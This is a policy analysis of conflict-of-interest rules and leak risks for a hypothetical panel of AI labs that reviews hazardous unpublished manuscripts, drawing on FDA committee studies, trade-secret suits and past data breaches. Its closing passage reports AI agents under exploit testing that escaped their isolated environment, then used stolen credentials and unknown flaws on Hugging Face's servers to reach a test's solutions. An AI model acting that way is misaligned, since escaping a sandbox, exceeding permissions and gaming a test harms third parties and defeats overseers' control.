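The surveys don't give a rate per review either. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers misuse one manuscript in every 200 reviews. A scientist whose papers have gone through 60 reviews would then have a 26 percent chance of having been a victim at least once (1 − 0.995⁶⁰), so about a quarter of such scientists could truthfully complain even at this low rate. At the same rate, the panel's 180 reviews would produce roughly one case a year. The panel's true rate might well be higher, because most of its reviewers would work for companies that compete with the authors, whereas journal reviewers usually work at universities.

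### Do competitors mark each other down?

Delay is easier to study than theft because experimenters can see the scores reviewers give. *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) tested how competitive incentives affect reviewers. In a laboratory, 144 people played a simplified version of scientific publishing, in which they made pictures for exhibitions and decided which of each other's pictures to accept.

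Competition made the pictures more varied but also led to more unfair reviews and less agreement among reviewers. Times Higher Education reported that participants marked down rivals to improve their own chances. Reviewers rejected more pictures, but the ones they accepted were no better. The equivalent on the panel would be more restrictions with no gain in safety.

The panel would probably see the same effect, but not at the same size. The participants were playing a game, so scoring unfairly couldn't damage their careers. On the panel, a reviewer who delays a competitor mainly helps their employer, though they would also benefit somewhat if they owned shares in the company. The finding about disagreement seems more worrying. Honest reviewers will already differ over how dangerous a paper is, so a chair who sees one harsh review can't tell whether the reviewer is being cautious or trying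 to delay a competitor.

### What AI companies claim in court

Recent trade secret lawsuits suggest how much AI companies value this kind of knowledge. *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) cites lawyers who say companies are turning to these suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have relatively few other legal protections for AI technology.

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model. The company alleged that he had copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. According to The SF Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), xAI claimed that the material could save OpenAI and other competitors billions of dollars in research and years of effort, and that Li had admitted the theft in a handwritten document.

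The following month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had hired away staff to get xAI's source code and its methods for launching data centres. Brittain reported in *Elon Musk's xAI accuses rival OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* that OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not anything OpenAI had done. xAI had partly caused this problem by obtaining a court order that kept Li from starting at OpenAI until he had deleted xAI's files. OpenAI withdrew his job offer, and since he never worked there, the court had no reason to infer that OpenAI had used anything he took.

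Lin dismissed an amended version of X.AI's suit in June and did not allow the company to amend it again. She held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A lab that asked a returning reviewer what they had read might make a similar argument, although the reviewer would be in a worse position because of their signed promise.

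Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, concerns hardware rather than AI research. Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) reported Apple's allegation that OpenAI's hardware chief encouraged job candidates to bring Apple parts to their interviews. OpenAI said it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets. At a hearing in October, a judge said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple. OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed material while the case continues. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI alleged that an employee who had gone back to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts (The Straits Times, *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*). Apple replied that it has policies against using former employers' confidential information.

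xAI gave the figure of "billions" while asking a court for help, and the alleged theft covered far more than any manuscript would, so the figure shouldn't be read as a valuation. Still, companies that go to court over a departing engineer's files will think hard before they send unpublished methods to a competitor's engineers. A panel could lose members over this fear even if its reviewers never misused anything.

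### Hiring, preprints and reputation

The same lawsuits also support the best argument that the danger is small, which is that review adds little if labs already lose so much knowledge through hiring. Eight xAI engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and Apple says OpenAI employs more than 400 of its former staff. Li had worked at xAI for about a year and a half. Someone in that position knows far more about how a competitor trains its models than a reviewer could learn from four or five manuscripts a year, and California law does little to stop them from using general know-how in a new job.

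Preprints, the papers that researchers post before formal peer review, also reduce the concern by shortening a rival reviewer's head start. If the panel clears a manuscript in two weeks and the authors post it the next day, the reviewer has had a lead of about two weeks. But preprints don't limit the lead on details the panel restricts, because those details are never posted.

Reputation gives reviewers another reason to behave. *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity* asked 1,573 researchers to rate a list of questionable practices, and they put using someone's idea without credit among the most serious. So few people train frontier models that an accusation would follow a reviewer from job to job. The labs would also deal with each other repeatedly, so a lab that abuses other people's papers would put its own at risk. In the example, each lab submits eight or nine manuscripts a year,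 and its four reviewers write about 18 reviews.

An experiment at Johns Hopkins University suggests that reviewers are rewarded for accepting others' work only when people can see who reviewed them. In *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*, 50 members of six laboratories solved problems and reviewed each other's solutions. Under open review, each solution that a player accepted raised by 2 percent the chance that others would accept the player's own next one. Under closed review, accepting solutions brought no significant reward. The effect under open review was small and only just statistically significant. It would also have a drawback for a hazard panel, because two labs that cleared each other's papers as a favour could let something dangerous through.

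Repeated dealings should discourage reviewers from delaying a rival's paper more than from quietly learning from it, because a reviewer who calls a paper dangerous leaves a verdict on file. The chair could check whether one lab's reviewers recommend restriction unusually often. Suppose honest reviewers recommend it in 20 percent of cases, and the chair becomes suspicious when a lab's reviewers do so in seven or more of their 18 reviews a year. An honest lab would reach seven by chance in about 5 percent of years. With seven honest labs, there is a 31 percent chance each year that at least one comes under suspicion, so the chair would need several years of verdicts before accusing anyone.

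## Which conflict-of-interest rules help, and what do they cost?

If a chair needs several years of verdicts before accusing a lab's reviewers of bias, the panel also needs rules that limit the harm in the meantime. The usual first rule is recusal, which stops a lab from judging its own work. On the hypothetical panel, recusal leaves 36 reviewers, 24 of them rivals. Of the 7,140 possible groups of three, 97 percent include at least one rival and 75 percent include at least two, so competitors would decide most cases.

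### Excluding every rival

Under the rules in *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2017 edited by the Japan Esophageal Society*, committee members abstain from voting if they have a financial tie to a company that makes a related drug or device, or to one of its competitors. They also abstain if they wrote a study used as evidence for the guidelines. Members declare their own conflicts, so the rule can miss a tie that someone hides or forgets.

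A similar rule would remove all 24 rivals from each case and leave the 12 independent reviewers with 15 reviews a year each. The panel could pay for those hours, so the loss of expertise is the bigger problem. If only four of the 12 independent reviewers have recently worked on large training runs, a random group of three would include none of those four 25 percent of the time (56 of 220 possible groups). If the rivals stayed in the pool and all had such experience, the figure would be under 1 percent.

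Outside experts on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) advisory committees normally stay out of a meeting if they have a financial conflict of interest, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office. The FDA can waive the conflict if the interest is too small to matter much, or if the committee's need for the member's expertise outweighs it. The FDA must then publish the nature and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting.

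The FDA rarely grants waivers on the committees that review opioids. Across 17 meetings between 2018 and 2025, it issued 496 invitations, which led to 15 recusals and one waiver. The waiver went to a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. A hazard panel could copy the FDA's practice of giving written reasons for waivers, but it couldn't keep waivers so rare. Because rivals make up two-thirds of the eligible reviewers, the chair would have to sign one for most manuscripts.

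### Conflicts on drug committees

Studies of the FDA's committees give some idea of how much conflicts change votes. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, read the transcripts of 221 drug meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one voting member or consultant declared a financial conflict. At 22 percent, more than half of the committee's members had one. Recusals occurred at about 1 percent of attendances.

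Lurie and colleagues then recalculated the votes without the conflicted advisers. In 76 meetings with a suitable yes-or-no vote on a product, this usually made the result less favourable to the drug but never reversed the outcome. They also mention a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, outside their sample, where excluding the conflicted advisers would have reversed the outcome for two of the drugs, and the committee would have recommended taking them off the market. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for advisers without conflicts.

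The 76 unchanged outcomes offer a hazard panel only limited reassurance, because it has three reviewers per case, whereas the drug meetings had a median of nine members and four consultants. Suppose an honest reviewer recognises a dangerous paper 80 percent of the time, the reviewers err independently, and the majority decides. Three honest reviewers would restrict the paper in about 90 percent of cases. If one of the three always votes to clear it, both of the others must recognise the danger, and the figure falls to 64 percent. Similarly, if honest reviewers wrongly restrict a harmless paper 20 percent of the time, replacing one of them with a reviewer who always votes to restrict raises the panel's error rate from about 10 percent to 36 percent.

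Lurie and colleagues found that members with ties to a competitor were about 20 percent more likely than members without conflicts to vote *for* the drug under review. The FDA took this as evidence that financial interests don't corrupt votes, since these members seemed to vote against their own interest. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) extended the data to early 2008 and to committees on medical devices and biological products. It found no evidence that having a conflict increases votes in favour of that interest, though the FDA had paid for the study.

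A less reassuring explanation from Lurie and colleagues is that people with any tie to industry may be somewhat more sympathetic to industry in general. They also suggest that the FDA's screening may have removed the worst conflicts involving the drugs' own makers. The equivalent on a hazard panel would be a shared preference for publishing, and recusing only the authors' colleagues would not remove it.

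*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), a later and larger study of 15,739 votes from 379 meetings, did find bias among some members. Compared with members without ties, the odds of voting for a drug were 1.49 times as high for members with a financial interest only in its sponsor, and 4.97 times as high for members who sat on an advisory board solely for the sponsor. If members without ties voted yes 60 percent of the time, the first group would do so about 69 percent of the time and the second about 88 percent. Members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors showed no significant difference from members without ties.

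This suggests that the panel should worry more about a consultant who works for one lab than about an evaluator with contracts at several. It is also a reason to pay reviewers from a common fund. But a full-time employee of one lab has an exclusive tie, and probably a much stronger one than most drug advisers had. The FDA's voting members are outside experts who may hold shares or consult, so a small effect among them is weak evidence about engineers whose whole income comes from a competitor.

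Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, studied a US law that in effect excluded experts with conflicts of interest from drug committees. Average expertise fell sharply, and votes for approval went up, which nobody had intended. They found stronger evidence that expertise and other personal characteristics drive votes than that financial ties do. This is a good reason for the panel not to exclude all rivals before it has found independent reviewers who can replace them.

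### Disclosure

Disclosure imposes little burden and excludes no reviewers, which probably explains its popularity. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah report in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes it. A reviewer who works for a competitor says so, and readers of the review are supposed to allow for that.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, in which 147 undergraduates acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, along with an adviser's suggested value. Estimators always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when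 the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. In one version of the experiment, a bold note under the suggestion told the estimator that the adviser gained from high estimates, and in another there was no such warning.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested $16.48, advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16, and advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. The advisers also gave private estimates, which earned them money if accurate. They exaggerated by $3.32 over those estimates when the conflict was undisclosed and by more than $7 when it was disclosed.

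Cain and colleagues give two explanations. An adviser may feel less guilty about shading the truth once the listener has been warned, or may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount the advice. Listeners don't discount the advice enough to make up for the added bias. In a related experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after showing them a number 50 percent too high or too low. Some students also read a warning that the number came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The misleading numbers still skewed these students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

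Later experiments are more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss two in which disclosure reduced bias, one where advisers could build a reputation and one where listeners could punish bad advice. They object that advisers in those experiments often gave figures outside a range they knew to be correct, so a listener who later saw the answer could tell they had lied. In ordinary life, a biased adviser can usually claim to have made an honest judgement, and may even believe it. Cain is defending his own results, but the distinction between detectable lies and biased judgement seems right and is useful for a hazard panel.

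Disclosing conflicts of interest should work better when the review form asks for specific claims that someone can check. If a rival reviewer writes that three labs already know the method in the refusal paper, the panel can at least ask those labs. Disclosure will help much less with the overall judgement of danger, because nobody can disprove a rival's claim that the paper would greatly help criminals.

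Disclosure is also harder to correct for in hazard review than it was with the coin jars. Estimators who read the warning knew that the adviser wanted a high number, but a chair who learns that a reviewer works for a competitor doesn't know which way to correct. The reviewer may want to restrict the paper to keep a private advantage, or may want it published so that their own lab's engineers can use it openly.

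Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites a study finding that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A 2012 federal law had little effect on companies' average payments to prescribers, and the companies paid more to fewer doctors.

The questions on a disclosure form also matter. In January 2002 the FDA drafted rules that required advisers at product meetings to state the type and value of each conflict and whether it involved the sponsor or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that nearly everyone complied, but the rates of conflict and recusal barely changed. The rules didn't require the competitor's name, and the share of disclosures that included it fell from 54 percent to 1 percent. A hazard panel's form should ask for the competitor's name, because without it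 a chair can't spot two labs doing each other favours.

Reviewers should also have to disclose who funds their employers. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) argue that the FDA has paid less attention to representatives from advocacy groups that drug companies support. A reviewer from a safety non-profit could look independent on a form that covers only personal income, even if a member lab funds the non-profit.

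### Random assignment

A reviewer who wants to read, delay or approve a particular manuscript without proper scrutiny must first be assigned to it. Reviewers can already try this at many computer-science conferences, which let them bid for the papers they would like to review. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe collusive bidding among authors, and reviewers who mark down competing papers or inflate the scores of collaborators. They think declarations of conflicts and anonymous review reduce such behaviour but can't reliably prevent it at scale.

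*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020) considers random assignment as a remedy for manipulation. If the chair always picks the best-qualified person, a reviewer can often predict which papers they will get. The chair could instead cap each reviewer's chance of receiving a given paper, say at 50 percent, and draw lots within that limit.

The drawback of a random draw is that it sometimes passes over the best-qualified person. Suppose the chair has one seat for a rival on the refusal paper and rates the 24 candidates for knowledge of the subject. The best scores 10, the second scores 8, and the average is 5. Compared with always choosing the best, tossing a coin between the top two halves the best candidate's chance of getting the paper but lowers the expected score from 10 to 9. Drawing from all 24 cuts that chance to about 4 percent but lowers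 the expected score to 5. With these numbers, the coin toss looks better. It would lower the expected score much more if only one person really understood the subject.

Random assignment makes a planned favour or theft harder to arrange, but it does nothing to stop reviewers from taking advantage of whichever papers they are assigned.

### Do rivals check each other or trade favours?

The argument for keeping some rivals on the panel is that they have good reason to review papers closely. An engineer at a competing lab won't care about the authors' publication date and is well placed to notice a risk they left out. If several labs share a panel, each would be scrutinizing the others' work.

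But the same labs can also do each other favours, and a chair can limit this by balancing the seats. US law already requires federal advisory committees to be balanced in the views they represent, as Ackerley and colleagues note. For a hazard panel, the important balance is between reviewers from rival labs and independent reviewers. This table compares four ways to fill the three seats, assuming that all lab reviewers and four of the 12 independent ones have recent experience of large training runs.

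| Who fills the three seats | Reviews a year per independent reviewer | Reviews a year per lab reviewer | Cases where rivals have a majority | Cases where nobody has recent experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw after the authors' colleagues withdraw | 5 | 4.3 | 75% | 0.8% |
| Three independent reviewers, drawn at random | 15 | 0 | None | 25% |
| One rival and two independent reviewers | 10 | 2.1 | None | None |
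| Two rivals from different labs and one independent reviewer | 5 | 4.3 | All | None |

Using one rival and two independent reviewers seems the best of these options. Each independent reviewer would do ten reviews a year, about 100 hours of work, and the panel would always have someone who knows current practice.

Suppose two labs agree to clear each other's papers. If the chair draws the single rival at random from 24 people, each lab gets a seat on one in six of the other's papers. Each lab submits eight or nine papers a year, so each would have about one or two chances a year to help the other, with only one vote in three. That vote could still matter in a close case, as the fall from 90 to 64 percent showed, but neither lab could count on the other being drawn for the paper it cared about.

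The labs don't need an agreement to go easy on each other, though. If all seven want an easy panel, any rival who wins the draw can be lenient and expect leniency in return, and random assignment doesn't prevent that. On the drug committees, members with ties to a competitor were kinder to the product than members without conflicts, which hints that this is a real possibility. The picture-judging experiment by Balietti and colleagues suggests the opposite danger, since competition made reviews harsher and less consistent. It isn't obvious which would be more common on a hazard panel, but leniency seems more likely for ordinary papers, and obstruction for a paper that would give its authors a large commercial lead.

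Rivals can check each other's factual claims, such as whether a method is new or what it would cost to reproduce, much more easily than they can check each other's votes on whether a paper is too dangerous. The panel could therefore let rivals advise without voting. FDA committees have included non-voting industry representatives, although GAO reports that the FDA's commissioner announced in 2025 that the agency would remove them where the law allowed.

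Two independent reviewers would then vote, and the chair would settle disagreements. If each reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, they will disagree in 32 percent of cases, so the chair would decide about 19 of the 60 manuscripts a year. That gives the chair a lot of power, so the chair shouldn't work for a member lab either.

A rival without a vote can still sway the independent reviewers, who would be in much the same position as the students who saw the coin jar for ten seconds. Cain and Banker describe further experiments in which people followed advice they distrusted because refusing it would have looked like an accusation. Fewer people followed it when they could refuse without the adviser watching. With little extra effort, the panel could have its independent reviewers write down a first opinion before they hear from the rival, and vote in private afterwards.

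### Work and jobs after the review

These voting rules don't address what reviewers remember when they return to their own labs. One response is to separate reviewing from work on related projects at the reviewer's lab. Accounting firms had a similar problem when they sold consulting to the companies they audited. Cain notes that by 2000 many firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, and Loewenstein and colleagues mention regulation that later separated the two.

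A hazard panel could require anyone who reviews the refusal paper to stay off their own lab's work on refusals for six months. With one reviewer from a rival lab per case, each lab reviewer handles about two manuscripts a year, so they would be under one such restriction at a time on average. If rivals held two of every three seats, they would be under about two. A large lab could manage that, but it would be tempted to nominate people whose work it could spare, who would tend to know less.

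The rule can't work for managers. Steven Gillis, whom Cistron accused of taking a gene sequence from a manuscript, was head of research at Immunex, so he would have overseen almost any relevant project there. The panel would have to refuse reviewers who direct research at a lab. Even for ordinary engineers, the rule covers formal assignments much better than casual remarks to colleagues.

Waiting periods apply the same idea to people who change jobs. They can apply before someone joins the pool, so that a person who left a lab last month doesn't count as independent. The FDA's disclosure form asks about consulting and speaking within the previous 12 months. Waiting periods can also apply after someone leaves the pool. Without one, an independent reviewer could read seven labs' unpublished work and then take a job at one of them, or be lenient with a lab they hope will hire them.

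Requiring independent reviewers to turn down lab jobs for six months after their last review would be a lot to ask. At 15 reviews a year and an assumed $200 an hour, the panel pays each of them only $30,000 a year. Some of the best candidates, who are already scarce, would probably decline to join. A milder rule would borrow from another question on the FDA's form, which asks about interests still under negotiation. Reviewers who started talking to a lab about a job would declare it at once and receive no new manuscripts, but they could still use what they had already read. A six-month wait would protect a competitor's short-term plans but not the training settings in a restricted paper, which may stay valuable for years.

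### Outside audit

An outside auditor can check whether the panel follows its own rules. GAO's audit of the FDA is a useful model because GAO examined the agency's process rather than the merits of any drug. In 2019 the FDA withdrew its guidance on how it judges financial conflicts, and by March 2026 it had not published a replacement, more than 13 years after a law first required such guidance. The public therefore couldn't tell whether the agency was treating similar cases alike. GAO asked the FDA to set a date for new guidance and to publish its current method in the meantime, and the health department agreed. The audit took 17 months, so this kind of check is too slow to rely on for correcting the review of a particular manuscript.

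A hazard panel's auditor should also have a new group review a random sample of decisions. Navaie's second review by a new committee starts when someone challenges a restriction, but authors have no reason to challenge a verdict that clears their paper. A random sample would catch decisions that were too lenient as well as those that were too cautious.

If biased reviewers distort four of the year's 60 verdicts and the auditor re-examines a sample of six, the sample has a 35 percent chance of including at least one distorted verdict. Over three years at the same rate, the chance rises to 73 percent. The audit would add 18 reviews a year, a tenth of the panel's normal load. A different verdict wouldn't prove bad faith, since honest reviewers also disagree, but the auditor could look for a pattern in who voted which way.

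Wang and colleagues propose a less time-consuming check for conferences, in which an AI system reads each human review, infers a score from it and flags comments that seem too harsh or superficial. On a hazard panel, this could help the auditor choose cases to examine more closely, in addition to the random sample. Besides the hours it takes, each full re-review exposes a possibly dangerous manuscript to three more people.

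## How likely is a central store of manuscripts to leak?

Each extra reader is one more person who could lose or steal a manuscript. The central store adds a different risk, because one successful theft could expose everything in it. Labs already keep their own copies, but someone who broke into one lab's archive would find a few dangerous papers among many harmless ones. The panel's store would hold the papers that labs had already picked out as possibly dangerous.

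Keeping the labs' manuscripts in one store makes an expensive attack more worthwhile. After five years, the store in the running example would hold 300 manuscripts, about 43 from each lab. If a break-in costs $500,000, a thief pays about $11,600 per manuscript at a single lab, assuming they can find all 43, and about $1,700 per manuscript at the panel.

More people would also have access, because the 40 reviewers, the chair, the staff and whoever maintains the computers would all need accounts. If each reviewer had a 1 percent chance a year of having their password stolen, the chance of at least one theft among the 40 would be 33 percent a year. Each reviewer handles four or five papers a year, so after five years a stolen password would open about 22 papers if the account covered only that reviewer's cases, and all 300 if it covered the whole store.

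A manuscript could leak if an outsider breaks in, a panel staff member steals it, a reviewer or member lab misuses legitimate access, or somebody exposes it by accident. Comparable stores have had incidents of all four kinds.

### Break-ins from outside

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, is probably the closest match to the panel, because companies send it confidential material for expert review. Attackers broke into it in 2020 while it was assessing the first covid-19 vaccines. CCDCOE's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, a case file from a NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre, says they sent selected employees emails that seemed to come from colleagues. Malware in those emails let them intercept more email. EMA found that the breach affected only one IT application and that the attackers mainly wanted covid-19 material.

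Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech all acknowledged that the attackers had reached some of their documents through the regulator, EMA, according to RAPS, a professional body for specialists in drug regulation. A Dutch newspaper, citing sources close to the investigation, reported that a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies were responsible (Reuters, 2021). EMA's announcement did not say when the attack began, so outsiders couldn't tell how long the agency took to notice it.

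More than 40 megabytes of material from the review then appeared on the dark web, and anonymous senders emailed copies to journalists and academics. *The BMJ* was one recipient, and its article *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021) describes an email in which an official reported that the share of intact RNA in commercial batches of the Pfizer vaccine had fallen from around 78 percent to 55 percent. EMA approved the vaccine a month later. EMA said the individual emails were genuine, but that the attackers had combined material from different users and added titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. A thief could undermine trust in a hazard panel in a similar way, by publishing one reviewer's alarmed first opinion without the later discussion in which other reviewers answered it.

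An attacker used a stolen password to take information about software flaws from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Most of Mozilla's bug database, Bugzilla, is public, but only privileged users can read about unfixed security flaws. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) reports that one of these users had reused their Bugzilla password on another website, where a breach exposed it. The attacker had access from at least September 2014, and possibly from a year earlier, until Mozilla discovered the intrusion in 2015.

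The attacker read 185 non-public entries, including 53 on severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53 in the released browser. Of the other ten, three stayed open for 131, 157 and 335 days after the attacker read about them. Mozilla believes the attacker used one of the ten to collect private data from Firefox users on a Russian news site. Mozilla then required two-factor login for privileged users, reduced their number and limited what each could do.

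A software flaw loses most of its value once users install the fix, so 43 of those entries probably did no harm. A dangerous training method may have no equivalent fix. Labs could defend their own chatbots against the refusal trick, but people could still apply it to any model they had already downloaded. Old entries in a hazard panel's store would therefore stay dangerous longer than old entries in a bug database.

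Hackers also broke into Microsoft's database of unfixed flaws in 2013, but the public learned of it only in 2017. *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013* (Menn, 2017) is based on interviews with five former employees. The hackers, a skilled group, used a flaw in Java to take over employees' Apple computers and then moved into the company's network. The former employees said the database was protected by little more than a password. Microsoft discovered the breach in early 2013 and probably fixed the flaws within months.

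Microsoft then studied whether the attackers had used the flaws against anyone else. It concluded that hackers had used some of them in later attacks, but could have learned about them elsewhere. Three of the five former employees thought the study had too little data to be conclusive. Microsoft had relied partly on automatic crash reports, and most sophisticated attacks don't cause crashes. A hazard panel would find it even harder to trace the use of a stolen training method, because the thief could use it privately.

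Developers of Linux and related operating systems used the vendor-sec mailing list to discuss security flaws before making them public. The list had about as few resources as a new panel might have, and the people who ran its server no longer had time to keep the old system secure. Meissner (2011), the list's moderator, told its users in *Vendor-sec hosting and future of closed lists* that someone had broken into the server, probably on 20 January 2011, and had likely been reading the list's email. He noticed the break-in about five weeks after it happened.

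The messages weren't encrypted, and LWN's *The future of vendor-sec* adds that the attacker read Meissner's announcement, returned within hours and wrecked the server. The break-in made members ask whether they still needed the list. The software company Red Hat first heard of 69 flaws through it in 2008, but only 29 in 2010. Those 29 were about 4 percent of the flaws Red Hat fixed that year, and only four were severe. Most members who joined the discussion still wanted a private list but thought they should expect leaks. A hazard panel should regularly ask whether it still needs its store of manuscripts, since a store that rarely changes a publication decision may not justify the risk of keeping it.

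As far as anyone knows, attackers gained much less from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA ran a database in which chemical plants described their hazardous chemicals, security weaknesses and planned defences. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, someone got into it through a flaw in a remote-access device made by Ivanti. SecurityWeek reported that CISA had issued an alert about the flaw days earlier.

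CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says the agency detected the intrusion on 26 January and immediately took the system offline. Its investigators found no sign that the attacker had moved beyond the device or taken any data. The data were encrypted, and the attacker couldn't get the keys with the type of access they had. CISA still had to treat the breach as a major incident, and its notification letter (2024) to the plants is dated 20 June, nearly five months after it detected the intrusion.

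### Leaks by staff and members

The HackerOne employee who resubmitted other people's bug reports had to read them for the job, so stronger access controls would not have prevented the misuse. The panel's own administrators would have similar access. Reviewers and people at member labs would be harder to supervise than the panel's staff, because they use their own computers and answer to other employers.

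Microsoft's Active Protections Program, which began in 2008, gives security firms early details of flaws in Microsoft products so that they can protect customers sooner. In 2012 Microsoft accused a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPtech, of breaching its confidentiality agreement and exposing a major Windows flaw. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft also suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers in 2021, before a worldwide hacking campaign.

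In 2025 hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Microsoft had notified partners in its security alert programme about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro called a leak by someone in the programme "the likeliest scenario", according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft said it had several theories and did not comment on its investigation's findings. The timing suggests a leak, but the hackers could also have found the flaws on their own.

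Microsoft then restricted what it shares with partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. These partners now receive a general description of a flaw instead of code that demonstrates it, and only when Microsoft releases the fix. A 2021 Chinese rule gives companies and researchers 48 hours to report a flaw to a ministry. According to Claims Journal, the programme had at least a dozen Chinese members, which previously received information at least 24 hours before the public.

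A hazard panel with members in several countries could face the same conflict, because a reviewer's promise of confidentiality doesn't override a legal order to hand something over. The panel could copy Microsoft and send some members less detail. But a reviewer who can't see the training settings in the refusal paper can't judge how easily someone could reproduce the method, so the panel would lose part of the review it wanted.

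### Accidental exposure

Faulty software can open a store to people who would never have tried to break in. In November 2025 a bug in OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use for peer review, revealed the names of authors and supposedly anonymous reviewers. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, heard about the bug on the morning of 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. By then someone had copied details of more than 10,000 papers, 45 percent of the conference's total. ICLR later found that the flaw had appeared three weeks before the copying.

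People soon misused the names. One person posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers, and others harassed reviewers or offered them bribes. ICLR restored all reviews to an earlier version and gave every paper a new area chair, the person who weighs up its reviews. It could do this because it had a large staff of volunteers to handle its thousands of papers. The hypothetical hazard panel has only 12 independent reviewers, so it couldn't replace them if their names leaked. A company with a valuable paper under review would also have far more to spend on influencing them.

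A fault in another review site exposed the manuscripts themselves. Kohler (2026), in *Security notice 202601*, reports that on 16 January 2026 an attacker downloaded about 500 papers submitted to CCS, a computer-security conference. At 60 manuscripts a year, the hazard panel would take more than eight years to collect that many. The fault let any author download other people's submissions, but not choose a particular paper or see the reviews. It had been in the software since October 2025. Also on 16 January, university researchers told Kohler about a separate fault, dating from April 2024, that could have let an attacker run programs on the server. Kohler fixed both faults.

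Reviewers can also make copies without meaning harm. Wang and colleagues warn that many AI services store what reviewers type into them, and some conferences ban the use of such services for reviewing. If a reviewer pasted the refusal paper into a chatbot to check a calculation, the company that runs the chatbot might keep a copy.

### The chance over several years

If the chance of a breach in any one year is p, the chance of avoiding one for T years is (1 − p)^T, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^T. Assuming p is 3 percent, the chance of at least one breach is about 14 percent over five years and 26 percent over ten. By the end of five years, the store would hold up to 300 manuscripts.

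The formula assumes that p stays the same and that each year's outcome is independent of earlier years. But a store that grows more valuable will probably attract more attackers. Suppose p is 1 percent in the first year and rises by one point a year to 5 percent. The five-year chance is still about 14 percent, but a breach is more likely to come late, when the store is nearly full. If a thief takes everything in the store at the end of the year, the expected number of stolen manuscripts rises from about 26 to about 32.

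The 3 percent is only an assumption, and nobody can work out the true figure from a list of known breaches. A list leaves out the stores that nobody has attacked successfully, so it gives no idea of how many could have appeared on it. It also leaves out breaches that the owners never noticed or never announced. Microsoft's would have been missing until 2017. The effect on the estimate is large. Suppose a researcher finds eight breaches of comparable stores over 15 years:

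| Comparable stores in existence | Share of breaches that became public | Implied chance per year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 0.5% | 3% |
| 100 | One in three | 1.6% | 8% |
| 20 | All | 2.7% | 13% |
| 20 | One in three | 8% | 34% |

Even a complete count would mix government agencies with volunteer mailing lists. The formula is more useful for comparing designs. If a measure cuts p from 3 percent to 1.5 percent, the five-year chance of a leak falls from 14 to 7 percent.

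### AI agents as attackers

The older cases also come from a time when only skilled people could carry out a sophisticated break-in. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. The models ran in an isolated environment, with fewer of the refusals that normally stop them from hacking. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes how they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their programming packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to run code on its servers.

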